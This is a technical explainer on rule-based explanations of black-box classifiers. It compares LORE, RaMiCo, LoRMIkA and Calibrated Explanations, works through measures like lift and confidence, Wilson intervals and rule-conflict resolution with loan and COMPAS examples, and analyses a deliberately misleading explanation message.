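To find counterfactual rules, LORE lists every path in its decision tree that leads to another class and keeps the paths with the fewest conditions that the instance fails. In Guidotti and colleagues' example of the 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car, four paths lead to "grant".

| Path to "grant" | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
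| Age 18 to 25, employer | 1 |
| Age above 25, income at most 1,500, owns a car | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE returns the first two. A contradictory rule would have a count of zero. The count doesn't reflect how hard each change is, so becoming an employer counts the same as earning another 101.

Some counterfactual rules require changes that nobody can make. Guidotti and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The model rates a black defendant under 40 who has reoffended before as high risk, and the counterfactual rules for a lower risk are "age above 40" and "white". The defendant cannot act on the second rule, but it could show a judge that the model may be biased.

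RaMiCo, which Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025), in *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification*, introduce, looks for changes to a single feature.

1. Select some cases that the model puts in one class, and pair each with several cases from other classes. Some pairs lie close to the boundary between classes, some are typical of their class, and some are random.
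2. For each pair, copy one feature value at a time from the second case to the first, and query the model.
3. Whenever the prediction changes, record the feature, its old and new values, and the two classes.
4. Average the records that share the same feature and the same change of class.

For example, if raising age from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38 and from 28 to 33 each moves a case from class 0 to class 1, the rule is that raising age from about 30 to about 35 changes the class from 0 to 1. These rules describe the model as a whole. To explain one case, RaMiCo finds the most similar cases from step 1 and averages their records.

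Gagliardi and colleagues tested whether making the changes in a rule altered the model's prediction as expected. Averaged over five datasets and two black-box models, it did so 73.7% of the time for RaMiCo, 61.3% for LORE and 70.2% for rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the whole model. On a dataset about telephone customers, RaMiCo's success rates were 45% and 50% for the two black-box models. Gagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that changing one feature at a time can miss interactions between features.

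A contradictory rule cannot be tested this way because it does not specify a change. The only test is to count how often its conclusion holds among the cases it covers.

### The duality of "why" and "why not"

Confirmatory and counterfactual rules have an exact mathematical relationship when the rules are allowed no exceptions. Ignatiev and colleagues define two kinds of explanation for a model that can be expressed in logic.

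- A *"why" explanation* is a set of features that guarantees the prediction. As long as they keep the instance's values, the model gives the same answer whatever the other features are.
- A *"why not" explanation* is a set of features that can change the prediction. If they may take other values while the rest stay fixed, the model can give a different answer.

Both sets must be minimal, which means that removing any feature would break the definition.

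Every "why" set shares at least one feature with every "why not" set, because fixing the "why" features guarantees the prediction, yet changing only the "why not" features can change it. Ignatiev and colleagues prove the stronger result that the "why" sets are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every "why not" set, and vice versa. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore compute all those of the other kind without querying the model again.

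Their running example is a model that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts that the person skips long texts, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, the prediction is "read". This changes to "skip" only if the text is made long, or if it is made a follow-up *and* its author is made unknown. The "why not" sets are therefore {length} and {thread, author}. Taking one feature from each gives the "why" sets {length, thread} and {length, author}. Ignatiev and colleagues list only {length, thread} for this text, but {length, author} also guarantees the prediction, since the model predicts "read" for every short text by a known author.

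*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* applies the same relationship by using each exception that GeCo finds to identify conditions that could repair the rule.

Contradictory rules have no place in this scheme, because it allows no exceptions.

Because the guarantee covers every combination of values, it also includes people who cannot exist, a drawback that *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) sets out to reduce. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a married salesman with a high-school education earns at least $50,000. His education, occupation, marital status and family relationship ("husband") together guarantee this prediction. Changing any one of them can reverse it, but changing only his marital status would describe an unmarried husband, who cannot exist.

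Yu and colleagues solve this by first mining the data for rules about the features themselves, such as "if husband, then married". With that rule as background knowledge, the program leaves marital status out of the "why" explanation and no longer considers unmarried husbands when it answers "why not". It also lists the background rules it used so that a person can check them.

A contradictory rule avoids this problem because the applicant, a real person, meets every condition in its body.

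### How LoRMIkA finds all four types

LoRMIkA searches a neighbourhood of the instance in six steps.

1. **Select neighbours.** It measures the distance from the instance to every training case and finds the 40 most similar cases in each class. The least similar of these sets a cut-off, and every training case above the cut-off becomes a neighbour. A cap on each class keeps the larger one from dominating.
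2. **Generate more cases.** Half of the new cases lie between two neighbours. If the neighbours are 24 and 32 years old, the new case might be 26. For the other half, LoRMIkA takes one neighbour and adds part of the difference between two others, which can place the new case slightly outside the group. Values that are not numbers come from whichever of these neighbours is most like the instance.
3. **Label.** The black box predicts a class for every real and generated case.
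4. **Search.** The OPUS algorithm finds the *k* best rules by a measure that the user chooses, such as confidence, coverage or lift. It considers all combinations of conditions but drops a branch once no rule in it could enter the top *k*.
5. **Remove accidents.** OPUS adjusts confidence and lift with an m-estimate, and uses Fisher's exact test to reject rules that could easily be due to chance.
6. **Sort.** LoRMIkA puts each remaining rule into one of the four types.

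The labels come from the black box, so LoRMIkA's contradictory rules describe the model and not what happened to real people.

LoRMIkA also sorts its rules into types only after the search, whereas the loan search fixes the head and restricts the body in advance. LoRMIkA therefore returns a contradictory rule only if it ranks among the *k* best rules of all types. If most neighbours belong to the predicted class, ranking by confidence favours rules for that class and could exclude contradictory ones from the top *k*. A lender who always wants both rules should run a separate search for each.

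### A defendant rated "High"

Rajapaksha and colleagues demonstrate LoRMIkA on a 27-year-old man in the COMPAS data who has four prior offences. They merge COMPAS's "Low" and "Medium" ratings into one class, "Medium-Low". A random forest gives him a 65% probability of being "High". The table lists LoRMIkA's rules. Lift is confidence divided by the base rate of the class in the rule's head, so dividing confidence by lift gives the base rate.

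| Type | Rule | Coverage | Confidence | Lift | Confidence ÷ lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | Age 26 to 29.25 and a violent reoffence, so High | 0.24 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Contradictory | Fewer than 5 prior offences, so Medium-Low | 0.331 | 0.546 | 2.31 | 0.24 |
| Hypothetical supporting | More than 6 prior offences, so High | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.29 | 0.76 |
| Counterfactual | Age above 29 and fewer than 4 prior offences, so Medium-Low | 0.11 | 0.87 | 3.7 | 0.24 |

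The last column shows that the model rates 76% of the neighbourhood "High" and 24% "Medium-Low". These percentages apply only to the neighbourhood, not to all defendants, and they depend partly on how LoRMIkA selects and balances the neighbours. The lift of each rule therefore depends partly on those choices too.

The contradictory rule has a confidence of 54.6%, meaning that the model rates that share of neighbours with fewer than five prior offences "Medium-Low". This is more than twice the rate for the whole neighbourhood, which is 24%. By subtraction, the rate for neighbours with five or more prior offences is only about 8%. The contradictory rule has higher lift than the confirmatory rule despite its lower confidence, because only lift takes into account how rare the class is.

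Rajapaksha and colleagues conclude that the man is at a tipping point, because one more offence would take him out of the group covered by the contradictory rule. This is a fair reading of how the model treats similar cases. They also suggest that his predicted risk will fall if he does not reoffend for about two years. That does not follow from the counterfactual rule, which requires both an age above 29 and fewer than four prior offences. He already has four, so he would still fail the second condition after two years.

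For the same man, LORE gives the rule "age at most 27, so High". Anchors gives a rule with ten conditions, including his race, his sex and having three to five prior offences. The number of prior offences therefore appears both in Anchors' rule for "High" and in LoRMIkA's rule against it. The two rules are compatible because Anchors includes a feature if holding it fixed helps keep the prediction stable, even if its value is more common in the other class. Not every condition in this anchor is therefore a reason for the prediction.

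### Comparison with Anchors and LORE

Rajapaksha and colleagues compared the supporting rules of the three methods on four datasets with up to five black boxes each. These are the averages for the German loan data with a random forest. Stability is the overlap between the features in a method's two explanations of the same case, where 1 means the features are identical.

| Method | Coverage | Confidence | Conditions | Stability |
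|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.19 | 0.97 | 3.1 | 0.75 |
| LORE | 0.51 | 0.98 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| LoRMIkA | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 1.00 |

LoRMIkA had the highest coverage in 18 of the 19 combinations of dataset and black box, and all three methods had similar confidence in most of them. But each method defines its own neighbourhood, so 70% coverage in one is not directly comparable with 19% in another. On a large forest-cover dataset, LoRMIkA took about 38 seconds per explanation for every black box, while Anchors took 2 to 41 seconds and LORE took 7 to 289.

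LoRMIkA also had by far the highest lift, about 3.2 in the German example, but a rule with 70% coverage cannot have a lift that high. The cases a rule gets right all belong to the class it predicts, so that class's base rate is at least coverage times confidence. Lift therefore cannot exceed one divided by coverage, which is about 1.4 here. The averages for coverage and lift must come from different rules, presumably because LoRMIkA ran a separate search for each measure, and a user who sees one rule will not get both the high coverage and the high lift.

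LoRMIkA scored a perfect 1.00 throughout the stability test, which ran it ten times on each of 50 cases. The test covered only the supporting rules with the highest confidence, and it compared the features the rules used, not their thresholds. Nobody has shown that the contradictory rules are equally stable. They may well be less stable, since they often depend on the smaller class. The evaluation also involved no users, so it provides no evidence that contradictory rules help people make better decisions.

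### Is LoRMIkA still the only method?

Rajapaksha and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, LoRMIkA was the only algorithm that provided current contradicting rules. It no longer is, since BARBE finds them at least sometimes, as it did for the sentence about a movie.

*SQAPlanner* also produces contradictory rules. *LIMREF* (Rajapaksha and Bergmeir, 2022) does the same for forecasts, using data from 3,248 electricity meters. Both come from members of the LoRMIkA team and reuse its four rule types, so they are more extensions of LoRMIkA than independent alternatives.

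The forecasting version needs a different definition of a contradictory rule because a forecast is a number and has no opposite class. The conditions in the rule's body must still be true of the household, and the average forecast for similar households that meet them must differ from this household's forecast by more than a set margin. The average can be higher or lower, so one forecast can have two contradictory rules. One lists current habits that go with higher consumption than the model predicts for this household, and the other lists current habits that go with lower consumption.

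## Measuring which rule is stronger

Both loan rules beat the base rate of their class by 30 percentage points. Which of them is stronger depends on the measure.

Suppose a rule covers *p* past applicants of the class in its head and *n* others. The whole dataset contains *P* applicants of that class and *N* others, so the base rate π of the class is *P*/(*P* + *N*).

| Measure | Formula | I and C, so repay | J and R, so default |
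|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | *p*/(*p* + *n*) | 45/50 = 0.90 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Lift | confidence/π | 0.90/0.60 = 1.50 | 0.70/0.40 = 1.75 |
| Leverage | coverage × (confidence − π) | 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 |
| m-estimate, *m* = 10 | (*p* + *m*π)/(*p* + *n* + *m*) | 51/60 = 0.85 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Odds factor | (*p*/*P*)/(*n*/*N*) | 0.375/0.0625 = 6.0 | 0.175/0.05 = 3.5 |

Statisticians call the odds factor a likelihood ratio. Of the people who repaid, 37.5% had a high income and a clean record, compared with 6.25% of those who defaulted. The combination is six times as common among repayers, so learning that an applicant has it multiplies the odds of repayment by six.

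Each measure suits a different question. Confidence is how often the rule's conclusion held for the people it covers, and the m-estimate is a more cautious forecast of the same rate for future applicants. Lift is how many times more common the class is in the group than overall. Leverage multiplied by 200 gives the number of people above what the base rate predicts, which is 15 more repayers in one group and 6 more defaulters in the other. This helps a developer see which pattern affects the most loans. The odds factor is probably best for a loan officer, because it measures how far a fact should change someone's opinion of one applicant.

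Only lift ranks the contradictory rule first, because "default" has a lower base rate than "repay". A rule's confidence cannot exceed 1, so its lift cannot exceed 1/π, which is 1.67 for "repay" and 2.5 for "default". Even a confirmatory rule with no exceptions would have a lower lift than "J and R". The same effect gave the contradictory rule the higher lift in the COMPAS example. Lift compares two rules for the same class fairly, but it favours the rarer class when the rules predict different classes.

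The m-estimate has the opposite bias. A rule with an empty body scores 0.60 for "repay" and 0.40 for "default", so the confirmatory rule starts 0.20 ahead regardless of the evidence. Subtracting these base rates from the two rules' scores, 0.85 and 0.60, leaves 0.25 and 0.20, a much smaller gap.

*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* uses the name "confidence" for lift, which can mislead readers. Lift is the probability of a rule's body within a class divided by its probability overall. For "I and C" that is (45/120)/(50/200) = 1.5.

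Information gain, a common score in rule learning, is less suitable for a rule about one case. In *A Massive Local Rules Search Approach to the Classification Problem*, Malyshkin, Bakhramov and Gorodetsky (2001) point out that it gives people who fail the rule's conditions as much importance as people who meet them. The applicant is known to meet the conditions, so the outcomes of people who fail them matter less.

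### Turning two scores into one figure

If a display has room for only one number, the simplest choice is the confirmatory rule's score divided by the sum of both rules' scores. With confidence as the score, this is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.70) = 0.56.

| Measure | Confirmatory rule's share |
|---|---|
| Lift | 0.46 |
| Confidence | 0.56 |
| m-estimate | 0.59 |
| Odds factor | 0.63 |
| Leverage | 0.71 |

Both rules beat their base rates by the same 30 points, so the leverage share depends only on the sizes of the groups, 50/(50 + 20), or about 0.71. The share would be the same if both rules beat their base rates by only one point, so it is not a 71% chance that the applicant will repay.

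Another fault of the share by confidence is that it can fall even when the evidence strengthens the case for repayment. Two rules with empty bodies would have confidences of 0.60 and 0.40, and therefore a share of 0.60. The finished rules together favor repayment, because one multiplies the odds of repayment by 6 and the other divides them by only 3.5, but their share is 0.56.

The share also doesn't show how strong the rules are. Two rules with 90% confidence give a share of 0.50, and so do two rules with 55% confidence. And the two scores come from different groups of people, most of whom differ from the applicant in at least one of the four respects.

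A lender that wants a probability could compute the share for many past cases and record how often the model's prediction was right at each level. If the model was right in 80% of cases with a share near 0.7, the display could show 80% for such cases. Without this check, the lender can use the share only to rank cases for review.

### Allowing for small samples

Nine out of ten is less certain when it comes from 10 people than from 1,000. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. For an observed rate *r* among *k* people, its ends are

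(*r* + *z*²/2*k* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*k* + *z*²/4*k*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*k*),

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. It stays between 0 and 1, unlike the simpler textbook interval, which can go past 100% when a rule has few exceptions.

| Rule | Observed | 95% interval | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and C, so repay | 45/50 = 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.60 |
| J and R, so default | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.40 |

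The intervals overlap between 0.79 and 0.85, so it is somewhat uncertain which rule has the higher confidence. The overlap does not show that the two are equal, since two rates can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap slightly. More importantly, each interval lies above its rule's base rate. The confirmatory rule's interval is far above its base rate, but the contradictory rule's true rate could be as low as 48%, compared with a base rate of 40%.

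Dividing the intervals by the base rates gives approximate lift intervals of 1.31 to 1.59 for the confirmatory rule and 1.20 to 2.14 for the contradictory rule. The first interval lies entirely inside the second, so the contradictory rule's higher lift is weak evidence that it is the stronger rule, even if lift is the right measure.

### Why the best of many rules looks too strong

These intervals assume that the lender chose the rule before looking at the data, whereas the search picked the best of 15 bodies.

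Suppose a lender examines 15 separate groups of 20 applicants, and the true default rate in every group is 40%. Each group has about a 6% chance of containing 12 or more defaulters (60%), but there is a 58% chance that at least one group will, even though no group is riskier than any other. Among 1,000 such groups, at least one would almost certainly have as many defaulters as "J and R", which has 14.

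Selection also distorts the comparison between the two rules. Chance typically moves a 60% rate by about 7 points in a group of 50 people, and a 40% rate by about 11 points in a group of 20. Contradictory rules tend to cover fewer people, so selection will usually exaggerate the strength of the contradictory rule more than that of the confirmatory rule.

The best remedy is to count again on *held-out* data, cases that the search never used, but splitting the existing data leaves less for each step. If the lender had searched on 100 of its 200 loans and kept the rest for checking, about 10 people in the second half would meet J and R. Seven defaulters among those 10 would give an interval of 0.40 to 0.89, which reaches down to the base rate. A lender this small would do better to search on all 200 loans and check the rules on newer ones.

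If no newer data exist, the lender can correct for the number of rules, as in the Fisher's exact test that gave "J and R" a probability of 6.5%. The corrected probability for "I and C" is about two in a million. Luck is therefore a reasonable explanation for the contradictory rule but a very poor one for the confirmatory rule.

The same correction works for intervals. Dividing the 5% error rate by 15 raises *z* from 1.96 to about 2.94. The confirmatory rule's interval widens to 0.71–0.97, which is still well above 60%. The contradictory rule's interval widens to 0.38–0.90, which now includes its base rate of 40%. The correction is conservative because many of the 15 bodies cover the same people, so their scores are correlated. The divisor should count every body the search could have returned, including those a greedy search skipped.

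### Intervals in Calibrated Explanations

*Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that attaches an interval to every rule it shows. When a *calibrated* model gives cases a 90% probability, about 90% of them turn out as predicted, but many models' probabilities are systematically wrong. The method corrects the probabilities before explaining them, on the grounds that a faithful explanation of a badly calibrated model can do more harm than good.

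The correction uses a technique called Venn-Abers, which needs a set of labelled cases that the model did not see in training.

1. The model scores these calibration cases and the new one.
2. The program adds the new case to the calibration set with the label "no" and fits a curve that turns scores into probabilities and never falls as the score rises. The curve gives the new case a probability *p*₀.
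3. It repeats step 2 with the label "yes", which gives *p*₁.
4. The interval runs from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and the single best estimate is *p*₁/(1 − *p*₀ + *p*₁).

For an interval of 0.78 to 0.86, the estimate is 0.86/1.08 ≈ 0.80.

This differs from a Wilson interval, which is easier to see with Venn prediction, a simpler relative of Venn-Abers. Venn prediction adds the new case to a fixed group and calculates the group's rate twice, once with each label. If the group is the people who meet I and C, the repayment rate is 45/51 = 0.88 with our applicant counted as a defaulter and 46/51 = 0.90 with the applicant counted as a repayer. For people who meet J and R, the default rate is between 14/21 = 0.67 and 15/21 = 0.71. These intervals are 2 and 5 points wide, compared with 17 and 37 points for the Wilson intervals. They measure how much the added person's label can change the rate, but not how much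 the rate might differ in another sample of borrowers.

According to *Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024), the guarantee is that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, because the case must have one label or the other, but nobody knows in advance which probability that is. A wide interval is a warning that few calibration cases resemble this one, but a narrow interval may not contain the rule's true confidence.

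To build a rule, the method changes one feature at a time and recalculates the probability. It tries every other value of a categorical feature, while for a numeric feature it finds the nearest threshold and tries three typical values from the other side. The rule's weight is the original probability minus the average of the recalculated probabilities. The method uses the ends of the recalculated probability intervals to calculate an interval for the weight.

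In a diabetes example, a patient's calibrated probability of having the disease is about 0.60. The rule "glucose above 106.5" has a weight of 0.11 towards diabetes, so lower glucose values would bring the probability down to about 0.49 on average. The patient's low age and low number of pregnancies each have a weight of about 0.07 towards "not diabetic". Blood pressure also has a weight towards "not diabetic", but the interval for that weight includes zero, so blood pressure may have no effect.

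All these conditions are true of the patient, and some favour the prediction while others oppose it, so the display resembles the confirmatory and contradictory pair. However, a weight describes how the model responds to changed inputs. It does not come from counting a group of people, so it has no coverage or confidence, and a loan officer could not use it to learn how often renters who are new in their jobs default.

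Calibrated Explanations can also combine two or three conditions into one rule. According to its source code, it tries the combinations of alternative values and averages the resulting probabilities and interval endpoints. The Venn-Abers guarantee applies to cases from the same source as the calibration set. An invented patient with altered glucose and age may not resemble those cases, so the averaged interval is best read as a rough sign of uncertainty.

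*Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) comes closer to the loan rules by applying the technique to a decision tree. Each path through the tree becomes a rule that gives a probability interval for the cases it covers. But like LORE's trees, this tree cannot provide a contradictory rule.

### What the tests of Calibrated Explanations found

Löfström and colleagues tested the 2023 method on 25 public datasets with random forests and boosted trees. When they explained the same 20 cases 30 times with an unchanged model, the weights were practically identical. This stability is an advantage over methods that draw random neighbours, but it is expected because the calculation has almost no random steps.

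In a harder test, Löfström and colleagues drew new training and calibration sets each time and retrained the model. The weight of the most influential feature had an average variance of 0.015 for boosted trees and 0.012 for random forests, close to the variance of 0.016 in the models' own probabilities. They conclude that the method is fairly robust, because the explanations changed about as much as the models did. But a variance of 0.015 is a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is larger than the glucose weight of 0.11 in their example. If a lender retrained its model on another sample, the leading rule's weight could fall to zero or double.

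The experiments did not measure whether the intervals had the right width. They also involved no users, and Löfström and colleagues left user studies to future work. In *Calibrated Explanations for Multi-class*, Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2024) extended the method to more than two classes and evaluated how well the new probabilities were calibrated.

Calibration does not always help. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) reports the effect of Venn-Abers on 150 combinations of dataset and test split. For XGBoost, a type of boosted trees, it reduced log-loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, by 12.6%. For CatBoost, whose probabilities were already good, it increased log-loss by 2.1% and helped in only 24% of the combinations. A lender should check its model's calibration before trying to correct it.

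Wide intervals can still guide decisions. The user guide for Calibrated Explanations recommends caution and more calibration data when they occur. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hoarau, 2025) proposes uncertainty about the model as a criterion for rejection. However, more data will not always narrow an interval. RC Trust's *when calibration makes uncertainty look larger* (2026) describes Meltem Aksoy's research on uncertainty that arises because the calibration set mixes cases that do not belong together.

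### How rule learners settle conflicts

The methods rule learners use to choose a class when rules conflict can also measure which rule in a pair is stronger.

The simplest method is to follow the best rule. The rule with the highest confidence is "I and C", so the answer is "repay". Malyshkin and colleagues object that several rules often have similar quality, and that keeping only one can seriously bias the result.

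Voting uses all the rules. If each rule has one vote, the two loan rules tie. The rule learner CN2 instead adds up the past cases in each class that the rules cover. Together, the loan rules cover 45 + 6 = 51 repayers and 5 + 14 = 19 defaulters, so "repay" wins with 73%. This method counts people twice if both rules cover them, and a rule that covers many people can outweigh several rules that cover fewer.

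Malyshkin and colleagues pool the rules by taking every observation that at least one rule covers and counting it once. They test this on an extreme case with 100 observations, half of them true and half false. One perfect rule covers all the false ones, another covers all the true ones, and the new case satisfies both. No past case satisfies both, so the data contain no direct evidence about such cases. The pooled rule covers all 100 observations and is right for half of them, so the method rejects it and uses the base rate of 50% instead.

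Together, the loan rules cover 64 people, 47 of whom (73%) repaid. Malyshkin and colleagues score a rule by a weighted average of the share of its class that it covers and the share of the other class that it leaves out. With equal weights, "I and C" scores 0.66 and the pooled rule scores 0.59. The researchers regard such a drop as a common sign that rules conflict or fit chance patterns.

Naive Bayes multiplies the evidence. It starts with the base rate and treats the rules as independent within each class. For the loan applicant, the calculation is

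- repay: 0.60 × 45/120 × 6/120 = 0.01125
- default: 0.40 × 5/80 × 14/80 = 0.004375

and 0.01125/(0.01125 + 0.004375) = 0.72. The odds factors give the same result. The starting odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5 × 6/3.5 ≈ 2.57 to 1.

We can check this against the six past applicants who match both bodies, four of whom repaid (0.67). Naive Bayes is too optimistic because the two bodies are not independent. If they were, about 2.3 repayers and 0.9 defaulters would match both, but 4 and 2 actually do, and the excess is proportionally larger among defaulters. This check is weak, though, because the Wilson interval for 4 out of 6 runs from 0.30 to 0.90.

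### Learning new rules from the people in dispute

In *Resolving Rule Conflicts with Double Induction*, Lindgren and Boström suggest a second round of inducing, or learning, rules.

1. Find all the rules that cover the new case. If they agree, use their class.
2. If they disagree, collect every training example that at least one of them covers.
3. Split these examples at random, learn new rules from one half and prune them on the other.
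4. If the new rules that cover the case agree, use their class. Otherwise use naive Bayes, with the base rates of the collected examples.

A learner trained on all the data may choose conditions that separate the classes well overall but poorly near the disputed case. The second round therefore uses only data from the region where the rules conflict. In one version, examples that several rules cover count several times, so the overlap has more influence.

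Their example has 40 positive and 40 negative cases and three rules that cover the new one.

| Rule | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 12 | 3 |
| R2 | 14 | 3 |
| R3 | 6 | 27 |
| Total | 32 | 33 |

CN2's count gives "negative" by one example, because R3 covers so many examples. Naive Bayes gives "positive", with a score of 0.0079 against 0.0019 for "negative". Double induction also gives "positive", because a new rule from the second round covers the disputed case along with 23 positive and 3 negative examples.

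The second round achieves less on the loan data. With *m* = 10 and no random split, the greedy search on the 64 people finds the same two rules. The method then falls back on naive Bayes with a base rate of 73%, which gives 0.58 for "repay". This estimate is lower than the earlier 0.72 because independence is now a worse assumption, as anyone among the 64 who falls outside one rule must fall inside the other.

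| Method | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Best rule by confidence | Repay, 0.90 |
| One vote per rule | Tie |
| CN2's count | Repay, 51/70 = 0.73 |
| Pooled rule, if accepted | Repay, 47/64 = 0.73 |
| Naive Bayes | Repay, 0.72 |
| People who match both bodies | Repay, 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Second round, then naive Bayes | Repay, 0.58 |

Every method that chooses a class predicts "repay". The best rule's 0.90 is the least suitable estimate for this applicant because it leaves out the evidence against repayment.

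Lindgren and Boström compared the methods on 15 datasets. The rules never conflicted on four of them. The table shows accuracy on five of the other 11, using the version that gives the overlap more influence.

| Dataset | Cases with a conflict | CN2's count | Naive Bayes | Double induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 50.8% | 81.20% | 82.78% | 83.30% |
| Primary tumour | 49.2% | 37.50% | 37.50% | 38.33% |
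| Car evaluation | 34.1% | 78.04% | 77.59% | 86.82% |
| Nursery | 26.0% | 79.91% | 84.32% | 85.63% |
| Breast cancer | 21.4% | 73.81% | 75.00% | 75.00% |

Double induction was more accurate than CN2's count on nine of the 11 datasets and more accurate than naive Bayes on seven, and it tied on the rest. Both differences were statistically significant. But the average gain over naive Bayes was only 1.3 points, and about two thirds of it came from the car data. The method also has to learn new rules for each new combination of conflicting rules, which takes time.

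An earlier method from the same two researchers, called intersecting rules, uses the people in the overlap directly, as in the 4 out of 6 above. They report that it beat naive Bayes and CN2's count on all 11 datasets in their test. Often nobody is in the overlap, so the method divides the rules into as few groups as possible, where the rules in each group still have people in common.

Lindgren and Boström also note that these methods do not measure how serious a conflict is. A conflict between two good rules is harder to resolve than one between nine good rules and one bad rule. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, propose such a measure for rules that explain neighbouring cases. It starts with the number of people covered by both rules, divided by the number covered by at least one. For the loan rules that is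 6/64, or 9%. The score rises if the rules use the same features, and it also depends on their confidence.

To reduce the conflict, their method then finds the condition that best separates the classes in the overlap and adds it to one of the rules, as long as that rule still covers its own case. On six datasets, this reduced the conflict score by an average of 10.6% and barely changed accuracy. The method could not change the loan rules because the six people in the overlap are identical on all four recorded facts.

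### When the contradictory rule is stronger

A third applicant has a clean record but no high income, rents, and is new in the job. If the model predicts "repay", the same search finds "C, so repay" and "J, R and no high income, so default". Subtracting counts in the loan table shows that the second rule covers 12 people, 11 of whom defaulted.

| Measure | C, so repay | J, R and no high income, so default |
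|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 95/130 = 0.73 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Lift | 1.22 | 2.29 |
| Leverage | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| m-estimate | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Odds factor | 1.8 | 16.5 |

The confirmatory rule is still stronger by both leverage and the m-estimate. Its leverage is higher because it covers so many people, and its m-estimate is higher because it starts from a higher base rate. Its share by leverage is 0.73, slightly higher than for the original applicant. Yet naive Bayes gives this applicant only a 14% chance of repaying, and one of the four past applicants who match on all four facts repaid. A lender that showed only the leverage share would make a doubtful prediction look safe.

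For a single decision, the lender should therefore compare odds factors and check whether the stronger rule's interval still excludes the base rate after correction for the search. Here, the wider interval that allows for 15 bodies runs from 0.49 to 0.99, above the 40% base rate.

The next step is to check how often the model was right in the group that the contradictory rule covers. Only one of the 12 people in that group repaid, so at most one "repay" prediction there can have been correct. The loan officer should review this application by hand rather than accept the prediction because of the confirmatory rule.

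The lender should not automatically reverse the prediction either. The model may use facts that the rules leave out, such as large savings, and 12 people is a small sample. If the officer finds a good reason of this kind, the officer should record it in the file beside the two rules. If such reasons turn up often, the lender should add the missing fact to the data it learns rules from.

Any change to the search, such as lowering *m* or the minimum coverage, should apply to both rules. Continuing to search only for a stronger confirmatory rule would make that rule more likely to look strong by chance.

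If the labels are the model's own predictions, a stronger contradictory rule means that the model's prediction for this applicant is an exception, and the confirmatory rule does not explain why. The lender can look for the reason by searching for rules again with more features.

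## Showing the two rules to a user

Once the lender has found and scored the two rules, it has to put them into words that a loan officer will read correctly. For the example applicant, the message could be:

> The model predicts that this applicant will repay.
>
> Of 200 past applicants, 120 repaid (60%) and 80 defaulted (40%).
>
> **For repayment**
> 50 past applicants had a high income and no previous default. Of these, 45 repaid (90%) and 5 defaulted. At the overall rate, 30 would have repaid.
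>
> **For default**
> 20 past applicants rented and had been in their job for under a year. Of these, 6 repaid and 14 defaulted (70%). At the overall rate, 8 would have defaulted. This group is small, so the difference could be due to chance.
>
> This applicant fits both descriptions. So did 6 past applicants, of whom 4 repaid and 2 defaulted.
>
> These figures show what happened to past applicants, not how the model made its prediction.

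A copy for the applicant could replace "this applicant" with "you". The same facts can also produce a misleading message:

> This applicant is 90% likely to repay. The model predicted "repay" because the applicant has a high income and a clean record. Customers with both are very reliable. The applicant's housing and short time in the job are a minor concern (support 7%).

Both numbers come from the loan table, but the message has at least six faults.

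- The 90% is the share of one group that repaid, not this applicant's chance of repaying. The methods that weighed the evidence on both sides put that chance between 58% and 73%.
- The word "because" turns a fact about past borrowers into the model's reason.
- "Customers with high incomes and clean records" could mean everyone with one or the other. That group has 170 people, of whom 120 (71%) repaid.
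- "Very reliable" and "minor concern" are opinions in place of counts. Fourteen defaults among 20 people are not a minor concern.
- The 7% is the share of all 200 applicants who met both conditions and defaulted. A reader could easily mistake it for the group's default rate, which was 70%.
- The message leaves out the base rates, the group sizes and the six people who fit both descriptions.

### Counts, group sizes and base rates

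*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) lists 20 cognitive biases that could distort how people read rules, along with possible remedies. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments on other tasks. Kliegr and colleagues stress that researchers still need to test the remedies on learned rules.

Neglecting sample size matters most for the pair of rules, because contradictory rules tend to cover fewer people than confirmatory ones. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the newborns were boys. Only 22% chose the small hospital, which is the right answer because small samples vary more. Later work found that people were most overconfident when evidence looked strong but was based on little data, as it is for a rule with high confidence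 and low coverage.

Kliegr and colleagues suggest writing "80 out of 100" instead of "80%", because people make fewer errors with counts. They also advise against giving a group's size as a percentage of the dataset, since people wrongly trust a sample more when it is a larger fraction of the whole. The 20 new-in-job renters are 10% of this lender's records. In a database of 20,000 loans, they would be only 0.1%, but equally good evidence about the group's default rate.

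Counts alone can also mislead when two groups differ in size, because 45 repayments look like far more evidence than 14 defaults, so the message also gives percentages. Kliegr and colleagues also recommend intervals. An officer comfortable with statistics could see "between 38% and 90%", the range that allows for the search, instead of the warning about chance.

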